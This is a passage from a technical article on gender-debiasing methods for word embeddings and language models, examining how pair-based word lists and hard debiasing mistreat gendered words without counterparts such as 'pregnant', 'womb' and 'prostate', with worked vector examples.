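# Gendered words without a counterpart, and how pair-based debiasing mishandles them

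## What it means for a gendered word to have no counterpart

Many methods for reducing gender bias in language models rely on a list of word pairs, such as he and she, king and queen, and mother and father. Swapping every listed word for its partner turns "She is pregnant" into "He is pregnant". "Pregnant" stays the same because English has no counterpart for it. The new sentence is true of some transgender men, but it is a strange thing to teach a model about the people "he" usually refers to. A program that swaps words throughout the training text will produce one such sentence for every "She is pregnant" it finds.

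Debiasing means changing a model, or the text it learns from, so that the model relies less on gender stereotypes. A gender pair is two words that a debiasing method treats as the same except for gender. An unpaired word is associated with one sex or gender and has no equivalent for the other.

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019) compared three debiasing techniques that all needed a ready-made set of gender pairs. One was their own, which trains a model to give paired words equal probability. In their closing discussion, they noted a drawback: "There are gender associated words which do not have pairs, like pregnant." They added that techniques that rely on pairs do not treat these words properly. They didn't estimate how many such words there are or measure how the techniques affect them.

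Three years earlier, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced one of the first pair-based methods, had already mentioned "beard" and "uterus" in a parenthesis as words that are "arguably gender-specific but which cannot be paired", without discussing them further. Later work has not closed this gap. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) presents a debiasing system that still swaps words from lists, and describes keeping the swapped text factually correct as a continuing challenge.

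### Words with partners and words without

Some pairs are close to perfect. Bartl and Leavy (2022), in *Towards Lexical Gender Inference*, quote the Merriam-Webster definitions of "nun" and "monk": a nun is a woman belonging to a religious order, and a monk is a man who belongs to one and lives in a monastery. Exchange "woman" for "man" and one definition very nearly becomes the other. "King" and "queen" work the same way, at least while both mean a reigning monarch. (A king's wife is a queen. A queen's husband is usually not a king.)

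No such exchange works for "pregnant", "womb", "prostate" or "beard". These words concern the body, so they follow sex. In *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) separate sex, which is a matter of physical characteristics such as chromosomes and genitalia, from gender, which is a social construct. English has no male term for a womb because there is no such male organ to name, so coining a new word wouldn't fill the gap.

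Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, describes software that reverses the gender of every character in a novel. It has more than 930 word mappings, counting plurals and possessives, but Draelos could find no "male equivalent" of pregnancy or childbirth and changed only the sex of the person in those passages. In the reversed *Great Gatsby*, a woman looks guilty "as if she had just got some poor boy with child". Draelos regards the pregnant men as an interesting result, not a failure, which seems fair for a novel whose readers know the genders have been reversed. A model's training text doesn't come with that context, so the sentence is just more evidence about which words go together.

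Another solution is to give the pregnancy to a different character. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) includes instructions for rewriting personal stories with the sexes changed. In one example, a male narrator has a pregnant wife. When the narrator becomes a woman and the wife becomes a husband, the narrator must be the pregnant one, so "My wife said she was feeling exhausted from the pregnancy" becomes "I said I was feeling exhausted from the pregnancy". The new version is biologically possible, but it tells a different story. No word list could produce this rewrite, because it moves the pregnancy from one character to another. The instructions tell the model to give up on a story if it stops making sense after the change.

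Some body words are closer to having a counterpart than others. "Ovary" and "testicle" name organs with matching functions, so one could defend them as a pair. "Prostate" is harder to pair. Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program generate analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y". It paired ovarian cancer with prostate cancer, and crowd workers judged the analogy appropriate to gender. But the prostate doesn't do what the ovaries do. The cancers match only in that each belongs to one sex, which is a much looser fit than "king" and "queen". "Beard" is less strictly tied to one sex, since some women have beards, as Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge. Draelos's list turns "bearded" into "haired", which shows how hard it can be to find a partner for such a word.

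For roles and labels, the gap comes from social habit rather than anatomy. Lakoff (1973) observed in *Language and Woman's Place* that if the United States had a married woman as president, there would be no name for her husband parallel to "First Lady". English has since gained "first gentleman", which shows that this sort of gap can close when the role opens up. Other gaps remain. *Word Routes*, a language column on Visual Thesaurus, lists "coquette", "jezebel", "vamp", "concubine" and "spinster" as words for women that have no exact male equivalent, and most of them are unflattering.

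"Spinster" has a counterpart by definition, since a bachelor is a man who has not married and a spinster is a woman who has not married. But Lakoff showed that the two words can't be used in the same way. Mary can hope to meet an eligible bachelor, but Fred can't hope to meet an eligible spinster, because "spinster" implies that the woman had her chance to marry and was passed over. "Master" and "mistress" differ even more. Both once meant someone with power over another person, but a man can now be a master of academic politics, while "mistress" survives mainly in its sexual sense. Even "widow" and "widower" are used differently. "Mary is John's widow" is ordinary English, but "John is Mary's widower" is not.

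Lakoff relied largely on intuition in the early 1970s, and a few of her judgments have probably dated, but her general observation holds up well enough. Whether "spinster" is unpaired or badly paired depends on how much meaning its partner must share, and people who have to fill in a list of pairs end up compromising. Draelos turns "chambermaid" into "manservant" and "nymph" into "satyr" and admits that neither is a true inverse. Draelos also changes "mayoress" to "mayor" but leaves "mayor" unchanged, because a modern reader would find a woman called a mayoress odder than a woman called a mayor.

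### Factual and stereotypical gender

"Nurse" differs from all of these words because it names a job that either a man or a woman can hold. Most nurses are women, so most sentences about nurses use "she". Bartl and Leavy warn that a program that infers a word's gender from the pronouns around it could label "nurse" female, even though its meaning is neutral.

Researchers distinguish factual from stereotypical gender. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a test of what language models know about gender, gives "woman" with "she" as an example of factual gender, and "nurse" with "she" or "pilot" with "he" as examples of stereotypical gender. Stereotypical gender is a social association that can differ between periods or cultures.

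"Pregnant" is harder to classify. Veloso and Schütze describe factual gender mainly as a property of nouns whose meaning includes being male or female, such as "sister". "Pregnant" isn't a noun, and it doesn't mean "female", but it describes a condition that nearly always implies the person's sex. *DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023), another test of the same kind, uses a wider notion called gender knowledge, which is the correct assignment of gender to words or people in context, based on pronouns, names, and historical and biological references. "Pregnant" is clearly a biological reference. The wider notion fits unpaired words better, so factual gender here means gender that belongs to a word's meaning or follows from its context, and stereotypical gender means gender that a model attaches to a word only by social association.

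Spelling does not always show which of the two kinds a word belongs to, because the same word can carry a stereotype in one sense and describe a fact about bodies in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that nursing is neutral as a profession, but they count nursing a baby, meaning breastfeeding, as specific to women.

### What a model stores, and what debiasing should change

A language model calculates with numbers, so it represents each word as a list of numbers called a word vector, or embedding. The vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined have 300 numbers each. A program called word2vec set those numbers by working through Google News articles and adjusting each word's list according to the words that tend to appear near it. As a result, words that people use in similar ways have similar lists. Systems like word2vec give a word the same vector wherever it occurs, while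 newer language models start from such a vector and then adjust it to the surrounding sentence.

The useful surprise was that subtracting one vector from another, number by number, often captures a relation between the two words. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the difference between "king" and "queen":

$$\overrightarrow{\text{man}} - \overrightarrow{\text{woman}} \approx \overrightarrow{\text{king}} - \overrightarrow{\text{queen}}$$

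The unwelcome surprise, which gave Bolukbasi and colleagues their title, was that the same arithmetic also yields

$$\overrightarrow{\text{man}} - \overrightarrow{\text{woman}} \approx \overrightarrow{\text{computer programmer}} - \overrightarrow{\text{homemaker}}$$

A language model produces text one word at a time. Given the sentence so far, it assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then adds a likely one. Gender bias shows up in those probabilities. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) compares two openings. After "The king laughed because", a good model should give "he" a high probability, since a king is male by definition. After "The salesperson laughed because", nothing indicates the person's sex, so a model that favours "he" reflects a stereotype.

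They also found a way to put numbers on the two influences. Each profession word gets a stereotypical score $x_s$ and a factual score $x_f$, both running from −1 for female to 1 for male, and the gap between the two pronouns' probabilities is then fitted with a straight-line formula:

$$P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she}) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b_0$$

Here $a_s$ is the effect of the stereotype, $a_f$ is the effect of the word's actual meaning, and $b_0$ is how far the model leans towards "he" when the word gives it neither cue. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, the values before debiasing were 0.262, 0.333 and 0.082. The stereotype's effect was therefore nearly four fifths as large as the meaning's, and the model also leaned modestly towards "he".

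Good debiasing would shrink the first and last of those numbers and leave the middle one unchanged. Bolukbasi and colleagues had much the same aim for word vectors: "nurse" should be equally distant from "he" and "she", while "man" should remain associated with "father". Applying that aim to unpaired words gives a fairly clear target. The model should give "he" and "she" about the same probability after "My neighbour is a nurse, and", but still give "she" a much higher probability than "he" after "My neighbour is pregnant, and".

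### Why engineers use pairs

Debiasing methods use word pairs roughly as experiments use control groups, to hold everything constant except the thing under study, which here is gender. A king and a queen are both royal, so the difference between their vectors shouldn't come from royalty. Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately oversimplified example in which "grandmother" is "wise" plus "gal" and "grandfather" is "wise" plus "guy". Subtracting one from the other cancels "wise" and leaves only gender.

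Qian and colleagues give a similar reason for building their training method on pairs, which is that pairs let the method change gender and leave the rest of the meaning alone. The method evens out how often the model uses "congressman" and "congresswoman", or "actor" and "actress", without pushing the model to change how often it talks about politicians relative to actors. Pairs are also easy to get. They used an existing list of 223 pairs and counted every other word as neutral, so an unlisted word like "pregnant" is treated as neutral, as "table" is.

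Pair-based debiasing assumes that every gendered word has a partner that means the same thing in every other respect. Bolukbasi and colleagues define gender pairs a little more cautiously, as words "whose definitions differ mainly in gender", and they knew that paired words can differ in other ways too. For example, "grandfather" can be a verb meaning to exempt old cases from a new rule, a sense "grandmother" lacks, and "man" can be a verb or an exclamation. When they checked, the differences between real pairs did not line up as neatly as the assumption implies.

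For words that have counterparts, the quirks of any single pair are a manageable problem, because combining pairs makes them matter less. Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs and found that one shared direction accounted for most of the variation. Adding more pairs doesn't help with "pregnant", which is left out of the calculation because it has no counterpart whose vector could be subtracted from its own.

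A word list can have equal numbers of female and male terms and still include a word with no counterpart. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, measures gender against a reference list of 21 female and 21 male terms. Twenty of the female terms pair with male ones, such as "woman" with "man" and "wives" with "husbands", leaving "pregnant" on the female side and "his" on the male side. The totals match only because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his".

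## How gender word lists are made, and what they do with words that have no partner

The debiasing method that Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016 needs three word lists: pairs that define gender, pairs to even out, and gendered words to leave unchanged. The method treats any word missing from the last list as neutral. Researchers still reuse these lists ten years later, so their gaps and mistakes have spread widely.

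The defining list has only ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John". The method uses them to find the gender direction, the line along which the vectors of such words differ. To check the pairs, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". They counted how often a word's vector was closer to the correct word in each pair. For "she" and "he", this was the case for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. "Mary" and "John" were more accurate for stereotypical words (87%) than for definitional ones (75%).

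Ten pairs aren't enough because those scores are so similar. A word's position between "she" and "he" shows that it leans female, but not whether the lean comes from the word's meaning or from social habit. People have to supply that knowledge through the other two lists.

WEFE's *Bias Mitigation (Debias)*, the guide to a software package for reducing bias in word vectors, includes a version of all three lists. One lists 52 pairs to equalise, which means moving the two words in each pair until they differ only along the gender direction. Most are predictable, such as "uncle" and "aunt", but the list also pairs prostate cancer with ovarian cancer, testosterone with estrogen, "Catholic priest" with "nun", "fella" with "granny", and "gelding" with "mare". A gelding is a castrated horse, so the obvious partner for "mare" is "stallion".

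Some of these pairs probably came from the analogies that a program generated for Bolukbasi and colleagues. "Mare" and "gelding" appear among those analogies, and seven of ten crowd workers accepted the pair. All ten accepted the two cancers. If so, whoever picked the list went from "these two words make a reasonable analogy" to the much stronger claim that "these two words should mean the same apart from gender".

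### From 218 words to 6,449

The list of words to leave alone is the most important one for unpaired words, because a word doesn't need a partner to be on it. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gendered words and treated all others as neutral, because gendered words are far fewer. This saves work, but a gendered word left off the list by mistake is also treated as neutral.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" draws its list of gendered words from 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases. The researchers looked each one up in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and kept it if its definition contained one of fourteen terms, such as "female", "man", "daughter" or "husband", in the singular or plural. They then checked the results by hand. They removed "mating" because the word applies to both sexes, although its definition mentions a male and a female. They also removed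 "vest", which WordNet defines as a men's undergarment, because people of any gender can wear one. With web search in mind, they counted doubtful cases as neutral. This left 218 words.

The 218 words include "womb", "uterus", "menopause", "maternity", "prostate", "sperm" and "beard", but not "pregnant" or "pregnancy". Bolukbasi and colleagues don't discuss the omission. The most likely cause is the dictionary step. A definition of a beard will probably mention a man's face, whereas a dictionary can define pregnancy as carrying developing offspring without using any of the fourteen terms. If that is the cause, the people choosing the words never saw "pregnant", so nobody decided that it was neutral.

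The words were also chosen somewhat unevenly. Bolukbasi and colleagues count "estrogen" and "rabbi", like "beard", as words with exceptions, since men have a little estrogen and some rabbis are women. Yet the list includes "beard" and "estrogen" but not "rabbi". It also includes some words without their partners. It has "actress", "waitress" and "heroine" but not "actor", "waiter" or "hero", so the method removes the male lean from "actor" but keeps the female lean of "actress". One can defend that, since many women call themselves actors.

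The 218 words covered only the common vocabulary, while the full set of vectors had three million entries. To extend the list, Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a program that looks for a flat boundary between the vectors of gendered words and all the others. They ran it on the rest of the three million entries and added every word it labelled as gendered. This added 6,231 words, for a total of 6,449.

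Bolukbasi and colleagues recognised that their classifier's raw accuracy, well over 99%, means very little. A program that called every word neutral would score 99.2% on the same data. They report an F-score of 0.627, which combines the share of flagged words that are gendered with the share of gendered words that the classifier flags. If the two shares were equal, each would be about 63%, and more than a third of the flagged words would be mistakes. When they gave the 218 gendered words as much weight as all the neutral ones together, the accuracy was 95.12%. That is respectable, but with three million words to label, wrongly flagging even one neutral word in a thousand would add about 3,000 false entries.

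All these scores measure agreement with the original 218 words. "Pregnant" is almost certainly one of the 26,377 common words, so Bolukbasi and colleagues trained the classifier on it as a neutral word. The classifier could not correct this mistake afterwards, because they ran it only on words outside the 26,377.

The exempt list that WEFE prints has fewer than 6,449 words, and it must have been made slightly differently from the published description. It includes common words that are not in the original 218, such as "teenager", "cousin" and "twins", so a person or a program added common words later, but "pregnant" and "pregnancy" are still missing.

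The list includes many terms from reproductive medicine, such as "obstetrics", "gynecologist", "endometrial cancer" and "uterine prolapse surgery". It also has odd entries, such as "chocolate eclair", "overnight delivery" and a scrap of word-processor formatting code, and many names, including "Joan Crawford", "busch" and "gonzales". A model debiased with this list would lose the link between pregnancy and women but keep any gender association it has for "chocolate eclair".

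The list is optional in the WEFE software. If the user doesn't specify which words to ignore, WEFE applies the method to every word. According to its guide, even "she" and "he" may then lose their gender.

### Partners made to order

Another way to handle an unpaired word is to find it a partner, which programs do readily. In the analogies generated after debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues list "uterus" with "intestine" (judged appropriate by one of ten crowd workers), "womb" with "fetus" (none), "menopause" with "puberty" (two) and "obstetrics" with "pediatrics" (three). These judgments were a useful check but not a strict one, since seven of ten workers accepted "semen" with "saliva".

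People do it too. One public list of masculine and feminine pairs, which circulates as a ready-made dataset, includes these:

| Masculine word | Feminine word | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| beard | toque | Very little: a toque is a hat |
| prostate | skene_gland | Both grow from the same embryonic tissue |
| prostatic_utricle | womb | Anatomists have traditionally traced both to the same embryonic ducts |
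| sperm | ovum | Both are reproductive cells |
| macho | effeminate | Both usually describe men |

It looks as if someone made this list by taking the 218 words of 2016, or a closely related list, and adding the missing partners. The two lists share odd entries, including "deer", "czar", "handyman", "baritone", "suitor" and both "beard" and "beards". Where the older list had a female word alone, this one often pairs it with a phrase made to match, such as "male_host" for "hostess" or "ballet_dancer" for "ballerina".

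The anatomical entries are carefully chosen to pair each organ with the one that develops from the same tissue in the other sex, such as "womb" with "prostatic utricle". This makes sense in embryology, but word vectors and language models depend on how people use words, and almost nobody uses "prostatic utricle". The prostatic utricle is a tiny pouch inside the prostate that doesn't carry a child, so the term doesn't fit the sentences where "womb" usually occurs.

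Other entries are mismatched in tone ("bloke" with "wench", "studs" with "minxes"). Some are misspelled ("adultor", "mentleman", "barnoesses"), so a program searching ordinary text will rarely find them. Some words also share a partner. "Fella" and "gentleman" are both paired with "lady", and "lad" and "chap" with "lass", so a program that swaps "chap" for "lass" and then swaps back may produce "lad".

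### Left out, exempted or mispaired

A list-maker can leave out an unpaired word, exempt it, or give it a false partner. Each choice leads to a different kind of error later.

A method treats any word left off the list as neutral by default. If it works on word vectors, it neutralises "pregnant" by removing the part of the vector that lies along the gender direction, which leaves "pregnant" no closer to "she" than to "he". If it swaps gendered words in the training text, it produces sentences like "He is pregnant". This error is the easiest to miss because the list has no entry for anyone to question.

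Exempting a word preserves its whole link with one sex, including any stereotype. That is right for "menopause", but WEFE's version of the list by Bolukbasi and colleagues also exempts "gynecologist", although either a man or a woman can be one. It exempts "socialite" too, which Bolukbasi and colleagues include in their main example of the problem, the twelve occupations that lean furthest towards "she".

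Giving a word a false partner changes its meaning the most. After neutralising and equalising, every neutral word is exactly as close to one member of a pair as to the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues intended this, so that "babysit" would be no closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". But if prostate cancer and ovarian cancer are treated as a pair, every symptom, drug and test that counts as neutral becomes equally related to both. The two diseases affect different organs, so some of the differences the method erases are medical. The damage is easier to see in swapped text, where pairing "beard" with "hat" turns "a man with a beard" into "a woman with a hat".

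For words like "womb" and "prostate", exemption seems clearly the best of the three. But it depends on someone remembering every such word, and even a careful team can easily miss an obvious one, as happened with "pregnant".

### Building the dictionary by program

Hand-made dictionaries of gendered pairs can lack very ordinary words. One that Tokpo and Calders (2024) tested had no entry for "herself", so when a biography of a woman named Laura was changed to be about a man named Anthony, it said he discovered programming "after teaching herself some Python". A program might miss fewer words than people do. *FairFlow*, their paper, describes a system that builds its own dictionary and asks the user for only one pair, such as "she" and "he".

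The system first finds gendered words. It runs Wikipedia text through BERT, a model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence the word is in. It then trains a small neural network to distinguish the vectors of "she" from those of "he", and applies that network to the other words in the text. Any word that scores above a set threshold in at least one sentence goes into the female or the male group.

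Tokpo and Calders find partners with a second network, which converts each vector into a new list of numbers. They train it to encode gender in the first few numbers and everything else in the rest. To find a partner for a female word, the system replaces those first few numbers with their averages across the male group, converts the result back into an ordinary vector, and gets a word from that vector. A word has a separate vector for each occurrence, so the system keeps the partner it finds most often.

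This works well for words that have partners. The example dictionary matches "heiress" with "heir", "niece" with "nephew" and "soprano" with "tenor". For other words, the program produces false partners. "Widow" becomes "man", "human" becomes "female", and "Jesus", "Peter" and "Robert" all become "Mary". "Baroness" becomes "baron", but "baron" becomes "lady".

"Widow" has a partner, "widower", so that entry is a mistake. One possible reason is that BERT splits less common words into pieces, and the system leaves out any word that BERT splits. The example dictionary also has no words for pregnancy or sexual anatomy. The same rule would exclude many anatomical terms, but it probably doesn't explain the absence of "pregnant", which is a common word. The first network learned only from pronouns, so it may favour words that refer to people.

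Even if the first network flagged "pregnant", the system could only give it a false partner or leave it out. Tokpo and Calders assume that a word with no partner must be neutral and say that such words make no difference. ("Human" shows that a neutral word can also be given a partner.) Automation produces pairs faster, but the design has no category for a word that is gendered and unpaired, so a better network or more text wouldn't help.

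Their comparison suggests that an automatic dictionary works almost as well as a hand-made one on average. They trained one version of the system with each dictionary, then had a separate classifier judge whether the rewritten texts had changed gender. On short biographies, the hand-made dictionary scored 98.9% and the automatic one 98.5%. On online comments, the scores were 78.0% and 70.7%. On court cases, the automatic dictionary did slightly better, with 76.5% against 74.7%. The classifier judged whole texts, in which most gendered words are presumably pronouns, names and family terms, so a text about a pregnant man could pass as long as it read as male.

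### Old lists in new work

In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) started from the 2016 words and sought a mathematical guarantee of fairness. Their models predict from a sentence of census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The guarantee, which they call a fairness certificate, is a proof that replacing a gendered word in the sentence with another gendered word can't change the prediction. For one of their models, they obtained the certificate on 45 of 50 test sentences.

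The proof requires gendered words to have nearly identical vectors, so Chen and colleagues trained the vectors to cluster. They first sorted the 2016 words into male and female groups by comparing each one with two reference lists. These lists are mostly parallel, with "uncle" in the same position as "aunt", but "beard" lines up with "braid" and "godfather" with "goddess".

They then matched every male word with "woman", "female" and 50 to 100 other words from the female group, and trained the vectors of each match to move together. A word with no true counterpart was therefore matched with dozens of false ones. Afterwards "womb" was among the fifty nearest neighbours of "male", at a distance of 0.0002, and slightly further from "female", at 0.0003. "Busch" and "gonzales" were also close neighbours of "male". Both names are on the exempt list that WEFE prints, so they are very likely mistakes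 by the 2016 classifier that are still in use a decade later.

Chen and colleagues inspected the neighbours by hand and judged the truly ungendered ones to be negligible. That is reasonable for predicting income, since a person's sex shouldn't affect the prediction and census sentences don't contain words like "womb". The same vectors would be poorly suited to processing medical notes.

Some newer work avoids partners altogether. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* uses the list mentioned earlier, which has "pregnant" among its 21 female terms, to score small patches of an image. For each patch it finds the 20 terms whose vectors are nearest, counts a female term as +1 and a male term as −1, and takes the average:

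$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the +1 or −1 of the $i$-th nearest term. The calculation needs equal numbers of female and male terms, because a longer female list would push scores towards female even for something with no gender, such as a blank wall. The terms don't need partners, because the formula never subtracts one word from its counterpart. A word like "pregnant" can therefore count as evidence of gender, although it couldn't appear in a list of pairs.

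But the rest of the meaning of "pregnant" counts as well. The study's images include nurses and babysitters, and a patch showing a hospital ward or a cot might lie near "pregnant" because of the setting, whatever the sex of the person in it. "Mother" has the same problem, but the list also includes "father", which can offset it. To check its choice of words, the study repeats its analysis with two lists that don't include "pregnant", one of family roles and pronouns and the other of first names.

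In another experiment, the study builds a gender direction by taking the difference between the average vector of the female terms and the average vector of the male terms. If it used the same list, "pregnant" made up one twenty-first of the female average, and no male term cancelled the pregnancy-related part of its meaning. A single unpaired word probably causes little distortion, but if a list-maker added "womb", "uterus" and "maternity", the direction would increasingly mix being female with being pregnant.

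## Removing a gender direction from word vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues compiled their three lists for a method they called hard debiasing, which changes finished word vectors and leaves the training text as it is. It finds the gender direction, neutralises every word outside the exempt list, and equalises the listed pairs. The method dates from a time when each word had one fixed vector, and most of the research on it appeared between 2016 and 2020. It is still the easiest way to see what happens to unpaired words, because anyone can check the arithmetic by hand.

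### Working through "pregnant"

Hard debiasing scales every vector to a length of 1. To compare two words, it multiplies their vectors number by number and adds the products. This sum, called the inner product, is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles, so it serves as a similarity score.

Suppose a vector had three numbers instead of 300. The first stands for gender (positive for female, negative for male), the second for health and the body, and the third for everyday life. Real vectors don't have such neat labels, but the method works in the same way. Here are three words:

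$$\overrightarrow{\text{she}} = (0.6,\ 0.64,\ 0.48) \qquad \overrightarrow{\text{he}} = (-0.6,\ 0.48,\ 0.64) \qquad \overrightarrow{\text{pregnant}} = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$$

"Pregnant" has a similarity of 0.87 with "she" and only 0.02 with "he".

**Finding the direction.** The method subtracts one word of each defining pair from the other, then looks for the direction $g$, of length 1, that best matches all the differences together:

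$$g = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_i \big(u \cdot (\vec{x}_i - \vec{y}_i)\big)^2$$

Here $\vec{x}_i$ and $\vec{y}_i$ are the vectors for the two words in the $i$-th pair. "She" minus "he" is (1.2, 0.16, −0.16). If "woman" minus "man" happens to be (1.2, −0.16, 0.16), the non-gender differences cancel and $g$ is (1, 0, 0), which contains only gender.

**Neutralising.** For every word outside the exempt list, the method removes the part of the vector that lies along $g$ and stretches what is left back to a length of 1:

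$$\vec{w}\,' = \frac{\vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g}{\|\vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

Removing the gender component (0.6) from "pregnant" leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which becomes (0, 1, 0) when stretched to length 1. "Pregnant" is still a little closer to "she" (0.64) than to "he" (0.48), because in this example "she" has a larger health component.

**Equalising.** The last step removes that leftover difference. The method takes the midpoint $\mu$ of the pair and removes its gender component, which leaves a vector $\nu$. It then places the two words on opposite sides of $\nu$:

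$$\nu = \mu - (\mu\cdot g)\,g \qquad \vec{x}\,' = \nu + \sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g \qquad \vec{y}\,' = \nu - \sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g$$

For "she" and "he", $\nu$ is (0, 0.56, 0.56), so the new vectors are (0.61, 0.56, 0.56) and (−0.61, 0.56, 0.56). "Pregnant" now has a similarity of 0.56 with both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues proved that, whatever the original vectors, every neutralised word ends up equally close to both members of every equalised pair, because the two members differ only along $g$ after equalising and a neutralised word has no component along $g$.

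Now take "uterus", which is on the exempt list, and give it the same starting vector as "pregnant". The method leaves it alone:

| Word and stage | Similarity with "she" | Similarity with "he" |
|---|---|---|
| "pregnant" or "uterus", at the start | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| "pregnant", neutralised | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| "pregnant", after equalising "she" and "he" | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| "uterus", after equalising "she" and "he" | 0.81 | 0.08 |

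The two words began with identical vectors and differ only in whether they are on the list. One now has no gender component, while the other is still strongly female. Their similarity has fallen from 1 to 0.8, although nothing about pregnancy or anatomy has changed.

If the vector for "nurse" also had a gender component of 0.6, the formula would remove it, as it does for "pregnant", because a vector doesn't record whether that component comes from biology or from hiring patterns.

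The analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues published show something similar in real vectors. Before debiasing, their program gave "breast" as the female counterpart of "prostate", and nine of ten crowd workers accepted it. After debiasing, it gave "colon", which six accepted. Debiasing exempts "prostate" but not "breast", so "breast" had lost the female component that made it a candidate. The program probably matched "uterus" with "intestine" for the same reason, since most of the organ words nearest to an exempt one are neutralised.

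### What neutralising amounts to

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that under certain conditions this kind of subtraction gives the same vectors as training on text in which every neutralised word is equally associated with both members of each defining pair. In such text, "pregnant" would appear near "he" as often as near "she", after adjusting for how common each pronoun is.

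That is a reasonable thing to want for "nurse" but a strange one for "pregnant". Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of bias doesn't distinguish words gendered by definition from words gendered by stereotype, and they conclude that anyone using the method has to know in advance which words to protect.

The match with the imaginary text is exact only if the vectors reproduce the word statistics of the real text perfectly, they have not been scaled to length 1 beforehand, and the method removes the difference between the two words in every pair, not only the main direction. Hard debiasing as published breaks the last two conditions, so in practice the match is approximate.

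Hard debiasing did well on the measures Bolukbasi and colleagues used. Crowd workers judged 150 generated analogies, and the share that a majority found stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%. Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed. One went from 62.3 to 62.4, another from 54.5 to 54.1, and the third stayed at 57.0. But these three tests cover general vocabulary, so a method could strip the gender from "pregnant" and a few dozen similar words without visibly changing the scores.

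### When the partner is false

Equalising does more damage than neutralising when the two words aren't really counterparts. The published list pairs prostate cancer with ovarian cancer. For this example, let the first number be gender again, let the second stand for the organ (positive for the ovary, negative for the prostate), and let the third stand for cancer:

$$\overrightarrow{\text{prostate cancer}} = (-0.36,\ -0.48,\ 0.8) \qquad \overrightarrow{\text{ovarian cancer}} = (0.36,\ 0.48,\ 0.8)$$

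The midpoint is (0, 0, 0.8), because the two genders cancel and so do the two organs. It has no gender component to remove, so $\nu$ is (0, 0, 0.8) as well, and the equalised vectors are:

$$\overrightarrow{\text{prostate cancer}}\,' = (-0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8) \qquad \overrightarrow{\text{ovarian cancer}}\,' = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8)$$

The vectors no longer contain any information about which organ is diseased. This follows for any pair from the equalising formula, in which both new vectors contain the same $\nu$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

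$$\vec{x}\,' - \vec{y}\,' = 2\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g$$

which is a multiple of the gender direction and nothing else. Every other difference between the two words has gone into the average.

"Urologist" means a doctor who treats the urinary tract and the male reproductive organs. Suppose it counts as neutral and its neutralised vector is (0, −0.6, 0.8). Before equalising, its similarity is 0.93 with prostate cancer and 0.35 with ovarian cancer. Afterwards, it is 0.64 with both. A search engine that relied on these vectors would lose a good reason to rank prostate cancer above ovarian cancer for someone looking for a urologist.

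The gender components have also grown, from 0.36 to 0.6. The two vectors are still 1.2 apart, but organ used to account for more of that gap than gender did, and now gender accounts for all of it. Debiasing exaggerates the gender of any mismatched pair to some degree, because the less two partners have in common, the shorter $\nu$ is, and the formula makes up the missing length with gender. In the earlier example, "she" and "he" were well matched, so their gender components rose only from 0.6 to 0.61.

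The exempt list doesn't prevent this, because exemption only stops the method from neutralising a word. If the word is also in a pair, the method still equalises it. Both cancers are on the list that WEFE prints, and so are "fella", "granny", "gelding" and "mare". "Fella" and "granny" differ in age as much as in gender, but after equalising, a neutral word like "pension" is equally close to both. Similarly, "breeding" ends up as close to "gelding" as to "mare", although a mare can have foals and a gelding can't sire any.

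Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that equalising can blur useful distinctions, such as the fact that only "grandfather" is also a verb. They offered a milder version, soft debiasing, which looks for a single transformation of the whole vocabulary that shrinks the gender component of neutral words while keeping the similarities between all words close to their original values. It removed less bias. It would still shrink the gender component of "pregnant", which remains among the neutral words, and it could also weaken the gender of exempt words such as "uterus", because the transformation applies to every word.

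### Building the correction into training

Hard debiasing adjusts word vectors after training. Two later methods change the training itself, and they treat unpaired words differently.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, objected that hard debiasing removes gender information that medicine and social science need. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, modifies GloVe, a program that learns vectors from counts of which words occur near each other. It reserves the last number in each vector for gender and tries to keep gender out of all the others. Training minimises a total of three terms:

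$$J = J_G + \lambda_d J_D + \lambda_e J_E$$

$J_G$ is GloVe's usual goal of matching the counts. $J_D$ pushes the last number of male words and the last number of female words towards opposite ends of the scale. $J_E$ deals with the neutral words:

$$J_E = \sum_{w \in \text{neutral}} \big(v_g \cdot w^{(a)}\big)^2$$

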